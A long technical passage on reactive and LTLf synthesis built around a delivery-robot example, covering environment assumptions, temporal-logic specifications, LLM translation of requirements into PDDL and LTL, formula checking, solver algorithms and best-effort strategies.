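Synthesis tools often take the assumptions and guarantees as one formula, "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". This formula is also true when an assumption is false, so a system that can make an assumption false can satisfy the specification without meeting the guarantees.

Suppose the designer assumes that, infinitely often, the robot is in B while the door is open, written GF(room = B ∧ open), and requires a visit to C if this assumption holds. The robot can make the assumption false by waiting in A forever. The implication is then true, even though the robot never visits C.

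The definition above rules this out, because the environment cannot force the robot into B. For formulas that the environment can enforce, *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* proves that some agent strategy enforces the implication exactly when some agent strategy achieves the goal under the assumption. The harder half of the proof uses the fact that one side always has a winning strategy in such a game. If no agent strategy enforces the implication, then some environment strategy makes the assumption true and the goal false against every agent strategy. Since that environment strategy enforces the assumption, no agent strategy can achieve the goal under the assumption.

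Engineers often write assumptions that the environment cannot enforce, however. Many of them use a restricted form of temporal logic called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). Besides initial conditions and rules for single steps, a GR(1) specification contains conditions that must hold again and again:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system. GR(1) is popular because a tool can solve it in time that grows with the square of the number of states.

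Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate the flaw with a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle shares the maze, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. The robot could do its task by waiting for the obstacle to pass. But the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot lets the obstacle go up, moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the specification no longer requires the robot to visit its own corners.

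They fix this by requiring a non-conflicting strategy, which means that after any finite part of a run, the environment can still continue in a way that fulfils its "again and again" assumptions. The robot in the corner violates this requirement. No rewording of the formula can express the requirement, because it depends on which continuations remain possible, and a formula of this kind is evaluated on one trace at a time.

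The usual algorithm therefore has to change. It computes the robot's winning states with three nested loops, each of which updates a set of states until the set stops changing. It accepts any state from which the robot can keep the environment from reaching one of the environment's goals. The new algorithm adds a fourth loop, which accepts such a state only if there is still a path from it to the robot's goal. In general, the method may also have to add some of the environment's goals to the system's guarantees.

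In theory the added loop is cheap. For algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once, the number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states. In practice the difference was large:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
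| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

The usual algorithm's strategies were small and quick to compute, but they were useless because the robot blocked the obstacle in all of these mazes. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, blocking became impossible and the gap between the usual algorithm and theirs narrowed. In the 3 × 20 maze, the usual algorithm then needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, while theirs needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds.

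A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment some way to succeed, but the real environment may be unable to take it. For example, if the obstacle had to return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right, the robot's new strategy could still block it.

The flaw also appears in current robot software. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesize supervisors that start a robot's actions and respond when they succeed or fail. If the environment is allowed to report failure every time, no supervisor can guarantee the task, so the designer must make some assumption about retries.

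One version of the assumption, GF(attempt → X success), is too weak because it holds whenever the robot infinitely often does something other than attempt the action. If the supervisor logs each failure before it retries, the environment can make every attempt fail without violating the assumption. The natural fix is to add a variable that stays true from the first attempt until a success. But if the supervisor gives up after one failure, no success can follow and the variable stays true forever. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to complete its task.

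Conner and colleagues had more success when they changed the guarantee so that the supervisor must, again and again, either reach its goal or have an attempt fail. If only finitely many attempts fail, it has to reach the goal. Among the versions without the extra variable, only this one gave executable controllers in all six comparisons, under both ways of encoding the actions.

They also use a known test for the flaw, in which a program replaces the system's guarantee with an impossible one and reruns the synthesis. If the system can still win from a state that can occur, it can do so only by breaking an assumption.

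### Environments that do not wait their turn

So far the robot and the environment have taken turns, and the order of those turns matters. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) distinguishes Mealy machines, where the environment moves first in each round, from Moore machines, where the agent does. An agent that had to name the door's position in the same round could always succeed as a Mealy machine but would have to guess as a Moore machine.

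Many environments can act at any time, without alternating turns with the agent. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) gives the example of a robot that serves coffee to customers, where several orders can arrive before the robot responds. The method divides all actions into the agent's and the environment's. At each point the agent's policy selects a set of actions, and the environment determines which one happens. The set must contain every environment action that is possible at that moment, so the agent can't prevent a customer from ordering.

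The agent also might never get a turn, since the environment could keep choosing its own actions. For example, an endless stream of orders could keep the robot from serving a single cup. Hofmann and Claßen therefore assume that the environment eventually stops.

Turn-based models also leave out how long a step takes. In the supervisors of Conner and colleagues, a step lasts from one decision to the next, however many seconds that is. The door's bound k is counted in such steps. Suppose a move takes 20 seconds, a wait takes 5, and the door sometimes closes for 30. A moving robot finds it closed at most twice in a row, but a waiting robot finds it closed about six times. A designer who measured k while the robot was driving would set it to 2, and the same door would exceed that bound when the robot waited.

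### Markov decision processes and accumulated risk

Assigning probabilities to the door's positions turns the robot's model into a Markov decision process. If the door is closed with probability 0.1 after every action, whatever happened before, the designer can calculate how likely the robot is to strand itself in C.

A robot that enters C with 4 units is stranded, as in the earlier example, only if it finds the door closed on arrival and after each of two waits, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If it has already waited once in B, it enters with 3 units, and finding the door closed twice is enough to strand it, so the risk is 1%. After two waits in B, the risk is 10%. An opponent could strand the robot in all three cases.

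A 1% risk of failure per trip may be tolerable for a single trip, but not for a robot that runs for months. If each trip fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 63%.

| Risk per trip | 10 trips | 100 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
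| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real failures often come in clusters, for example when a door jams for a whole day. The probability of at least one failure is then usually lower than the formula gives, and it never exceeds n × p. Keeping the risk per trip below 0.001% therefore keeps the total risk over 1,000 trips below 1%.

The rule "closed for at most two steps in a row" would remove the 0.1% risk from the model, because a robot that enters C with 4 units could then always get out. In the actual building, one trip in a thousand would still end with a stranded robot, because the door would sometimes stay closed for longer than two steps.

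## Stating the task and its limits in temporal logic

The model now describes the robot's actions and the door, but the task and the limit are still written in English. A synthesis tool needs them as formulas. The tool guarantees only that its strategy satisfies the formulas, so if a formula misstates the task or the limit, the strategy can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

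LTL formulas describe infinite traces. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is the version for tasks that end, such as a delivery. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) point out that an agent works on a task for a finite number of steps, even if nobody can bound that number in advance. They make the end explicit with a "stop" action that every strategy must eventually take.

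LTLf has the same symbols as LTL. A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, counting from 0:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next position and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position from now until just before that.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.

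A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Let A, B and C mean that the robot is in room A, B and C, respectively. The task is then F(C ∧ F A), which means that at some position the robot is in C, and at that position or later it is in A. In the shortest successful trace, the robot is in C at position 2 and in A at position 4, so the trace satisfies the formula.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it. The automaton for this task needs only three states: C not yet visited, C visited but no return to A yet, and done. It supplies the memory the robot needs in B to decide which way to go.

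In LTLf, X φ is false at the last position of a trace whatever φ is, because no position follows. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, written N φ here, which holds if φ is true at the next position or there is no next position. Some familiar formulas also mean something different on finite traces. The fairness assumption GF open requires the door to be open infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the door is open at the last position.

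### Some prefix or every prefix

A long-running robot produces one endless trace, of which each task is only a part. Aminof and colleagues apply LTLf to such traces through their prefixes. For an LTLf formula Φ, ∃Φ means that at least one prefix satisfies Φ, and ∀Φ means that every prefix does. The first expresses reachability and the second safety:

Task: ∃ F(C ∧ F A)

Limit: ∀ G(A ∨ battery ≥ 1)

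The quantifier matters as much as the formula. If a designer wrote ∃ G(A ∨ battery ≥ 1), the prefix containing only the starting state would satisfy it, and the robot could run flat at any time afterwards. A less obvious mistake is to put both the delivery and the battery limit under one ∃. The limit would then apply only until the robot had completed its delivery, and the robot could strand itself on its next trip.

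Confusing the two "next" operators can also make an assumption too strong. The assumption that the door is closed for at most one step in a row is ∀ G(¬open → N open). With X in place of N, any prefix that ends with a closed door violates the formula, because X requires a next position and that prefix has none. Since every prefix must satisfy the formula, it then means that the door never closes. A robot whose strategy relies on that assumption would have no plan for a closed door.

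### LTLf+ and behaviour without an end

Some requirements are neither reachability nor safety properties. LTLf+, a recent extension, adds two more quantifiers and allows formulas to be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, F(open ∧ N false) means the door is open at the last position of a prefix, since N false holds only there.

| Form | Prefixes that must satisfy Φ | Example |
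|---|---|---|
| ∃Φ | At least one | The robot visits C and returns: ∃ F(C ∧ F A) |
| ∀Φ | Every one | The robot never runs flat outside A: ∀ G(A ∨ battery ≥ 1) |
| ∀∃Φ | Infinitely many | The door is open again and again: ∀∃ F(open ∧ N false) |
| ∃∀Φ | All but finitely many | From some point on, the door stays open: ∃∀ F(open ∧ N false) |

LTLf+ can express exactly the same properties as LTL. Its advantage is that tools can build each part from an ordinary finite automaton, as they do for LTLf. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, study formulas that use only ∃ and ∀, known as obligations. The robot's whole specification has this form:

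∀Φ_domain → (∃ F(C ∧ F A) ∧ ∀ G(A ∨ battery ≥ 1))

Here Φ_domain describes the effects of actions and the behaviour of the door. Such formulas, called obligations, are common. They make up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications and 13 of 25 formulas in a collection from the research literature. In De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments, synthesis for obligations was about as efficient as for plain LTLf.

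### A plausible mistranslation

A word-by-word translation of "visit C and return to A" may give F C ∧ F A. This formula requires the robot to be in C at some time and in A at some time, in either order. The robot starts in A, so F A is true before it moves, and the whole formula is satisfied when the robot reaches C, even if it never returns to A.

In the current model, the limit hides this mistake. Waiting outside A drains the battery, so a robot that never violates the limit has to go home anyway. But if the building manager later installed a second charger in C, the robot could stay there forever without violating either formula.

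### Duties and rights

A task formula describes what the robot must do, but a designer may also want the robot to remain able to do a second task without having to do it. Zhu and De Giacomo call the mandatory task a duty and the optional one a right. Their example is a robot that has to clean a room in a circular hallway and should be able to recharge whenever it chooses.

Suppose the robot has 5 units of charge, and getting from the room to the charger takes 2. The route to the room that passes the charger uses 3 units, and the other route uses 4. The robot can clean the room either way, but it can only get back to the charger if it takes the first route, which leaves it with 2 units instead of 1.

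A strategy is right-aware if it meets two conditions. First, it must complete the duty against every behaviour the environment specification allows. Second, after every prefix of the run, including the last, the agent must be able to switch to a strategy that guarantees both the duty and the right. As with non-conflicting strategies, no formula evaluated on a single trace can express the second condition directly.

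The algorithm therefore first computes the set of states from which the agent can guarantee the duty and the right together, then looks for a strategy that completes the duty without leaving that set. A solution exists exactly when the starting state is in the set. The first step also yields the strategy for exercising the right, so the agent can store it and switch to it at any moment without recomputing it. Adding rights leaves the problem in the same complexity class as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

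The mathematics is the same regardless of who decides to switch, so an operator's option to call the robot back to its charger could be a right in the same sense.

Formulas for rights also have to be chosen carefully. Zhu and De Giacomo write the right to recharge as "eventually the battery is full". The delivery robot starts with a full battery, so F(battery = 6) is true of every trace from position 0 and would not protect the robot's right to recharge. F charge, which requires the robot to take the charging action, avoids this problem as long as the robot has not yet charged during the run.

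### Translating text into PDDL

Few people who know what a robot should do can write these formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. An early, discouraging result came from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 descriptions of planning problems, each with a correct PDDL version. Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

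A planner cannot detect this kind of error, because it may find a valid plan for a different problem. Comparing the text of two files does not work either, since many files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, add every fact that the goal implies, and check whether the graphs match once objects are renamed.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, still call specification the bottleneck and cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for one such benchmark. Newer models have overtaken those numbers. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on 60 Planetarium problems and allowed up to two repairs after the first attempt:

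| Model | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1-mini's low score suggests that the newer models did not succeed merely because the 60 problems were easy. However, the models received the action descriptions and had to write only the objects, the starting state and the goal. The English text was also close to the structure of the PDDL file.

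Problems with durations or quantities, such as a battery level, are harder to judge. The pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote for such problems, but at most 25% matched the reference file exactly. Some of the others may be correct but written differently, so the true share of correct files is unknown but lies between these figures.

Informal requests are a more realistic test. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) uses 90 goals written by employees of a company that plans video game tests, most of whom had no experience with PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the planning model provided, and the correct answer to those was to refuse. Six LLMs from 2025 answered 92% to 96% correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. For the delivery robot,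 "don't scratch the doorframe" would be such a goal, since its planning model has no fluent for paint, and a formula that seemed to cover it would be worse than a refusal.

Writing the whole model, including what each action does, is harder still. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model tools to edit PDDL files, check their syntax, run a planner and ask a second language model to review the resulting plan. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced plans that worked in a simulator for 89.6% of 106 problems. With the same language model, the best earlier method of generating PDDL reached 45.3%, and asking it directly for a plan reached 74.5%.

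The typical error was a missing precondition. In one domain, where a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, the generated models often let the arm take a ring from underneath another. Without the second language model's review, the success rate in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%. A working plan does not prove that the whole model is right, because it tests only the actions it contains. An effect missing from another action could cause trouble on a later task.

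### Translating text into temporal logic

Language models are less reliable at translating English into temporal logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 LTL formulas and four English versions of each. Without examples in the prompt, Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula from the English in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%. Adding examples raised these figures to 69.0% and 66.8%.

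Success fell as operators became more deeply nested and as the automaton for the formula grew. The length of the English sentence had much less effect. The formulas came from a random generator, and some nest temporal operators nine levels deep, whereas the robot's task has two levels. So the overall score probably understates how well the models handle ordinary requirements.

But realistic wording can be hard to translate. When Bayat and colleagues turned formulas into instructions for a vehicle moving among coloured regions, Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% back into formulas correctly. The later stages were far more reliable. The synthesis tool found a controller for 97.3% of the correct formulas it supported, and all of those controllers met their specifications.

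*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two errors that recurred across models. In one requirement, the models often wrote an implication in the wrong direction. Another requirement allowed only the user who started a call to talk and allowed the others only to listen. The models often included the part about the speaker and omitted the part about the listeners, or the reverse. Requirements whose phrases matched the operators directly caused few errors, even when people had rated them as hard.

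Tools that enforce the grammar of LTL and supply similar examples help small models write formulas, though they improve syntax more than meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that were syntactically valid rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share that were correct rose only from 7.1% to about 40%. Qwen2.5-14B, which already wrote mostly valid formulas, improved from 68.5% to 78.6% correct.

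### Learning a specification from examples

Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. The method learns an automaton for the task from records of earlier missions, which may have taken place elsewhere.

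The algorithm first arranges the demonstrations in a tree that branches wherever two of them differ, and counts how often each branch occurs. It then merges states with similar continuations, which lets the resulting automaton accept traces that nobody demonstrated. Finally, it turns the counts into probabilities, which represent the demonstrator's preferences.

Merging can generalise too far. Suppose one demonstration takes the delivery robot straight to C and back, and another includes a single wait in B. The algorithm may merge the states before and after the wait, turning it into a loop that can be repeated without end, even though the robot has enough charge for only two waits outside A on a round trip.

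To prevent such errors, a person writes the limit as a safety formula, and the algorithm tracks that formula's automaton while it learns. It merges two states only if they correspond to the same state of the safety automaton. With the limit "at most two waits", the states before and after a wait have different counts, so they stay separate. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the learned automaton then accepts no trace that violates the limit, if no demonstration does. Learning first and removing unsafe transitions afterwards is simpler and just as safe, but it distorts the learned preferences because the remaining probabilities have to be rescaled.

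Demonstrations alone show what people did, but not which parts mattered to the task. If every demonstrator happened to visit the wreck before the fish, the learned task may include that order. The proof covers only the safety formula, which someone still has to write correctly.

### Checking a formula

The easiest way to check a formula is to write down a few short traces, decide whether each should count as a success, and evaluate the formula on them. The table shows this check for the robot's task and two mistranslations. The second, G(C → F A), means "whenever the robot is in C, it later returns to A".

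| Rooms visited | Should succeed | F(C ∧ F A) | F C ∧ F A | G(C → F A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, B, A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C | No | No | Yes | No |
| A, B, A | No | No | No | Yes |
| A | No | No | No | Yes |

The successful trace satisfies all three formulas, so an engineer who tested only successes would miss both mistakes, which the failed traces reveal. Even a robot that never leaves A satisfies G(C → F A).

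An engineer can check limits in the same way, by breaking one requirement in a good trace and confirming that the formula rejects the result. For the battery, the most useful cases are at the boundary. The formula should reject 0 units in B but accept 1 unit in B and 0 units in A. The case with 1 unit in B would expose a formula mistakenly written as "battery > 1".

Programs can screen out some bad formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a generated formula is satisfiable (true for at least one trace) and non-trivial (false for at least one trace). These tests catch only gross errors. For example, reversing the implication in the robot's limit gives G(battery ≥ 1 → ¬A), which passes both tests but forbids the robot to be in A whenever it has any charge.

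Synthesis would expose that mistake, since the robot starts in A with 6 units and no strategy could satisfy the formula. Errors that make the problem easier are more dangerous, because the tool returns a strategy without warning. Examples include a requirement that is too weak, such as F C ∧ F A, or an assumption that is too strong, such as that a door never closes.

A reviewer can find missing parts of a formula by splitting the English requirement into clauses and matching each clause with a part of the formula and a trace that violates only that clause. "Visit C and return to A" has three clauses: the robot visits C, it is in A, and it is in A after visiting C. No part of F C ∧ F A corresponds to the third. A reviewer would have found the forgotten listeners in the phone call the same way.

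People also have to confirm that the formula means what they want, but most cannot read temporal logic. Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to approve the sentence before synthesis begins. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way. For F C ∧ F A, the sentence would be roughly "eventually the robot is in C and eventually the robot is in A", which many users would take to mean C first, then A. Showing them the trace that ends in C would make the mistake much easier to see.

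A language model is an uncertain substitute for this review. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic and compared 24 of its verdicts on generated PDDL files with their own. The model agreed with them in 13 cases. It accepted 3 of the 7 files that misrepresented the task and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files. The comparison did not include stronger models, which may do better.

Reviewers should check the English as well. In Bayat and colleagues' benchmark, people inspected each paraphrased sentence for which none of the five models produced the expected formula. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the models' average success rate by about 9 percentage points when the models were given no examples and about 11 when they were given some.

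## Computing a strategy that works against every allowed behaviour

Synthesis takes the robot's task, its limit and the rule for the door, and either returns a strategy or shows that none exists. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications*, Di Stasio (2024) translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic, and then solves a game on the result. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each input, so the game always has a definite position.

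### From formulas to a game

Many newer tools build the deterministic automaton directly, using formula progression. The program reads one position of the trace and works out what remains to be satisfied. For the robot's task, F(C ∧ F A), the whole formula remains until the robot is in C. After that, the robot only has to be in A at some later position. Once it is there, nothing remains. Each different remainder becomes a state of the automaton, which gives the three states described earlier.

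The limit needs an automaton with two states, "kept" and "broken". The rule that the door is closed for at most one step in a row needs three states: the door was just open, the door was just closed, and the environment has broken the rule.

The program then runs all the automata alongside the robot model. A position in the game consists of the robot's state and the state of each automaton. The room, battery level and door position already show whether the robot has stayed within its limit, so only the task automaton adds information. It has two unfinished stages, so the robot's 42 states give 84 positions.

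For a task, a limit and an environment rule of this kind, Aminof and colleagues solve three games in a row:

1. Find the positions from which the environment can keep its own rule forever, and discard the others.
2. Among these, find the positions from which the robot can keep its limit forever.
3. Remove every move that might leave that set, and find the positions from which the robot can still complete its task.

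The environment can always open the door, so the first game removes only rule violations. In the second game, the robot can stay within its limit in A with any charge, in B with at least 1 unit, and in C with at least 2 units if the door is open or 3 if it is closed. It cannot do so in the remaining seven of the 42 states. In four, it has already run flat outside A, and in three, it can no longer avoid doing so.

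The final strategy pursues the task wherever it can guarantee success and otherwise stays within the limit. It guarantees nothing once the door has stayed closed for two steps in a row, because the environment's rule does not allow this.

Some methods require the agent to respect its safety conditions only until it finishes its task, as in *Finite-trace and generalized-reactivity specifications in temporal synthesis* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2023). But the delivery robot's battery must not run out on later trips either, so its second game has to cover infinite runs.

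### Working backwards from the goal

The third game starts from the positions where the task is complete and adds earlier positions round by round. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* writes the standard calculation as follows, in slightly different notation:

Win₀ = the goal positions

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ Pre(Winᵢ)

Pre(S) contains every position in which the agent has an action that leads into S however the environment reacts. The program stops when a round adds no new positions, which must happen eventually because the number of positions is finite. The final set is the winning region.

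For the delivery robot, the first six rounds add these positions:

| Round | Has visited C | Room | Door | Charge needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | Either | 1 | Move to A |
| 2 | Yes | C | Open | 2 | Move to B |
| 3 | Yes | C | Closed | 3 | Wait |
| 4 | No | B | Open | 4 | Move to C |
| 5 | No | B | Closed | 5 | Wait |
| 5 | No | A | Closed | 5 | Move to B |
| 6 | No | A | Open | 6 | Move to B |

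In round 3, the robot is in C with the door closed. The door must be open at the next step, so the robot needs 1 unit to wait and then the 2 units from round 2. In round 4, it is in B with the door open. It uses 1 unit to enter C and needs 3 more if the door closes behind it.

In round 6, the robot is in A with the door open, and the door may close while it drives to B. If the door closes, the robot needs 5 units on arrival, so it must leave A with 6. A battery of 6 units is exactly enough. In the worst case, the robot has 5 units when it gets to B, 4 after waiting there, 3 in C, 2 after waiting again, 1 back in B and 0 when it reaches the charger.

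Two more rounds complete the region. A robot in A with too little charge can recharge, and a robot in B with too little charge to go on can return to A if it has at least 1 unit. The figures of 4 and 5 units in B are therefore the charge the robot needs to continue to C without recharging first.

The strategy stores, for each position, an action that leads to a position from an earlier round. The round number therefore falls with every action, which ensures that the robot finishes and gives it a deadline. From a full battery in A, it finishes within six actions. Choosing any action that stays in the winning region wouldn't be enough, because a robot could wait in A with a full battery forever and never deliver anything. The winning region can also serve as a filter for actions that another program proposes.

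### How much battery the door requires

The same reasoning gives the battery capacity for any bound k on how many steps in a row the door can be closed. The round trip takes four moves. The door can close just as the robot arrives in B and make it wait k times, and it can do the same in C. The required capacity is therefore:

4 + k + k = 4 + 2k

If the door is open at the start, no strategy can manage with less charge, because the environment can leave the door open while the robot is in A, close it for k steps when the robot enters B, and close it for another k steps when the robot enters C. Going back to recharge only returns the robot to where it began.

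The robot needs a battery of 4 units if the door never closes, 6 if k = 1, and 24 if k = 10. A poor measurement of k can therefore lead to a badly sized battery. In the earlier example, the same door gave k = 2 for a moving robot, which would need 8 units, and k of about 6 for a waiting one, which would need about 16.

If the door is unrestricted, no capacity is enough. The environment can close the door after the robot's first action, before the robot can reach C, and never open it again. As described earlier, fairness does not help either.

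In *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that must at some point decide to stop acting can use only the safety part of an environment specification. The bound k is a safety property, so the robot can rely on it. Fairness sets no deadline, so a fair door is no more useful to such an agent than an unrestricted one.

The same work considers limits that must still hold after the agent has stopped. Before stopping, the agent must reach a state from which nothing the environment does can break the limit. The delivery robot can stop in room A, where waiting uses no charge, but not in room B.

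### Why the worst case is so bad

LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like the earlier check on environment assumptions. The doubly exponential growth comes from building the automaton. Di Stasio's first step can produce a nondeterministic automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential. A program can then solve the game in time proportional to the game's size.

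Formula progression leads to the same growth. Each state is a combination of subformulas joined by "and", "or" and "not". There are 2ⁿ ways to make n subformulas true or false, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ in meaning. The robot's task has five subformulas: A, C, F A, C ∧ F A and the whole formula. Its automaton has three states, far below the bound of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

Such a gap is common. Aminof and colleagues cite experiments in which making the automaton deterministic often caused only polynomial growth, and note that the automata stay polynomial in size for all the patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. In the experiments of *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, the program ran out of time while building automata for only 30 of 1,145 specifications, with a five-minute limit on a laptop. However, it built a separate automaton for each part of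 a specification, which is easier than building one for the whole.

Computing a strategy is harder in practice for full LTL than for LTLf, although their worst cases are in the same complexity class. LTL automata read infinite traces, and researchers still lack a good way to make them deterministic. LTLf needs only finite automata, which a program can make deterministic with a textbook method that is simple to implement.

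A different kind of growth occurs every time, because an automaton must specify what happens for every combination of values of the variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, call this the alphabet explosion. They store the transitions as decision diagrams, which test one variable at a time and share identical parts. If the next state depends only on whether the robot is in C, the diagram tests only that variable.

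### What current solvers manage

Solvers differ mainly in when they build the automaton. Backward solvers first build the whole automaton by shrinking small pieces and joining them, then calculate the winning region as above. Forward solvers start from the initial position and build only the parts they need while solving the game. They can stop early, but they lose the benefit of shrinking the automaton first, and neither kind of solver is always faster.

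Duret-Lutz and colleagues' tool, ltlfsynt, works forward. For each position, it counts the successors whose outcome is still unknown. A position becomes winning as soon as one successor is winning if the agent chooses there, or once all successors are winning if the environment chooses. When the tool determines a position's outcome, it immediately updates the positions that lead there, and it stops once it has determined the outcome of the initial position.

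ltlfsynt was tested against seven other tools on specifications from the annual reactive synthesis competition, with 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. It solved more than any other tool, even without simplifying the specifications first. The test left out some specifications that were too large for every tool, so it shows which tool is best but not the method's limits. ltlfsynt also ranked first for LTLf in the 2025 competition.

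*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* combines the two approaches for specifications that consist of many requirements joined by "and". Its tool, Cosy, solves each requirement as a separate game. If one requirement is impossible, so is the whole specification, and the program can stop. Otherwise, Cosy merges all the losing positions of each game into one, shrinks what remains and combines the results. In a second version, the winning region for the requirements solved so far guides the search for the next. Cosy solved some specifications that the other tools could not. The second version solved slightly more than the first, but each was better on some problems.

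### When no strategy can guarantee the task

Suppose the robot's battery holds only 5 units and the door is open at the start. The door still closes for at most one step in a row. The robot needs 6 units to guarantee the delivery, so it has no winning strategy. One side always has a winning strategy in such a game, so the environment must have one. It can keep the door open while the robot is in A and close it whenever the robot arrives in B or C.

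If the door were closed at the start, 5 units would be enough, because the door would then have to be open when the robot arrived in B with 4 units, as round 4 requires.

If the model allows a door to close every time a robot approaches, a standard solver returns no strategy for getting through it, although a real door is unlikely to behave that way. Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin introduced best-effort synthesis for such cases in 2021. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every allowed environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. If some strategy can guarantee the task, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin also showed that finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than ordinary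 synthesis.

With a battery of 5, the robot can use this best-effort strategy:

- In A with less than 5 units, charge.
- In A with 5 units, move to B.
- In B with the door open, go to C and return as in the table.
- In B with the door closed, go back to A.

The robot always arrives in B with 4 units. If the door is open, it can now guarantee the delivery. If the door is closed, it returns to A with 3 units, recharges and tries again. It never runs out of charge outside A as long as the door follows its rule, but it could shuttle between A and B forever if the door is closed every time it arrives.

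No strategy dominates the robot's strategy. Suppose a rival succeeds in some case where the robot's strategy fails, and consider the first moment at which the two choose different actions. No strategy can guarantee success at that moment, because the robot's strategy ensures success whenever it reaches a point where success can be guaranteed. So some behaviour of the door would defeat the rival after its action, and some other behaviour would let the robot succeed after its own. Because the door may react differently to different actions, a single environment strategy can include both behaviours. The rival fails against that environment strategy and the robot succeeds, so the rival does not dominate.

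A best-effort strategy can be unsafe, even when the goal includes the battery limit. A robot that finds the door closed in B could wait once and then enter C with 2 units left. It would get home with an empty battery if the door stayed open, but would run out of power outside A if the door closed. This strategy is also best-effort, because it guarantees success whenever it reaches a state where that is possible, and otherwise keeps success possible until the door closes again.

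To rule out such gambles, a designer should enforce the limit first and apply best effort only to the task. The second of the three games above does this by removing the move from B to C whenever the robot has fewer than 4 units. This excludes the reckless strategy but still allows the cautious one.

### Guaranteeing as many objectives as possible

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, by Cao, Schewe, Tang and Zhu, covers the case where an agent cannot guarantee all its objectives together. The designer can give each objective a weight, and the program looks for the strategy with the highest total, counted in one of two ways. Max-guarantee synthesis chooses a fixed set of objectives in advance and guarantees all of them. Max-observation synthesis counts the objectives the agent achieves in its worst run, and the achieved objectives may differ between runs.

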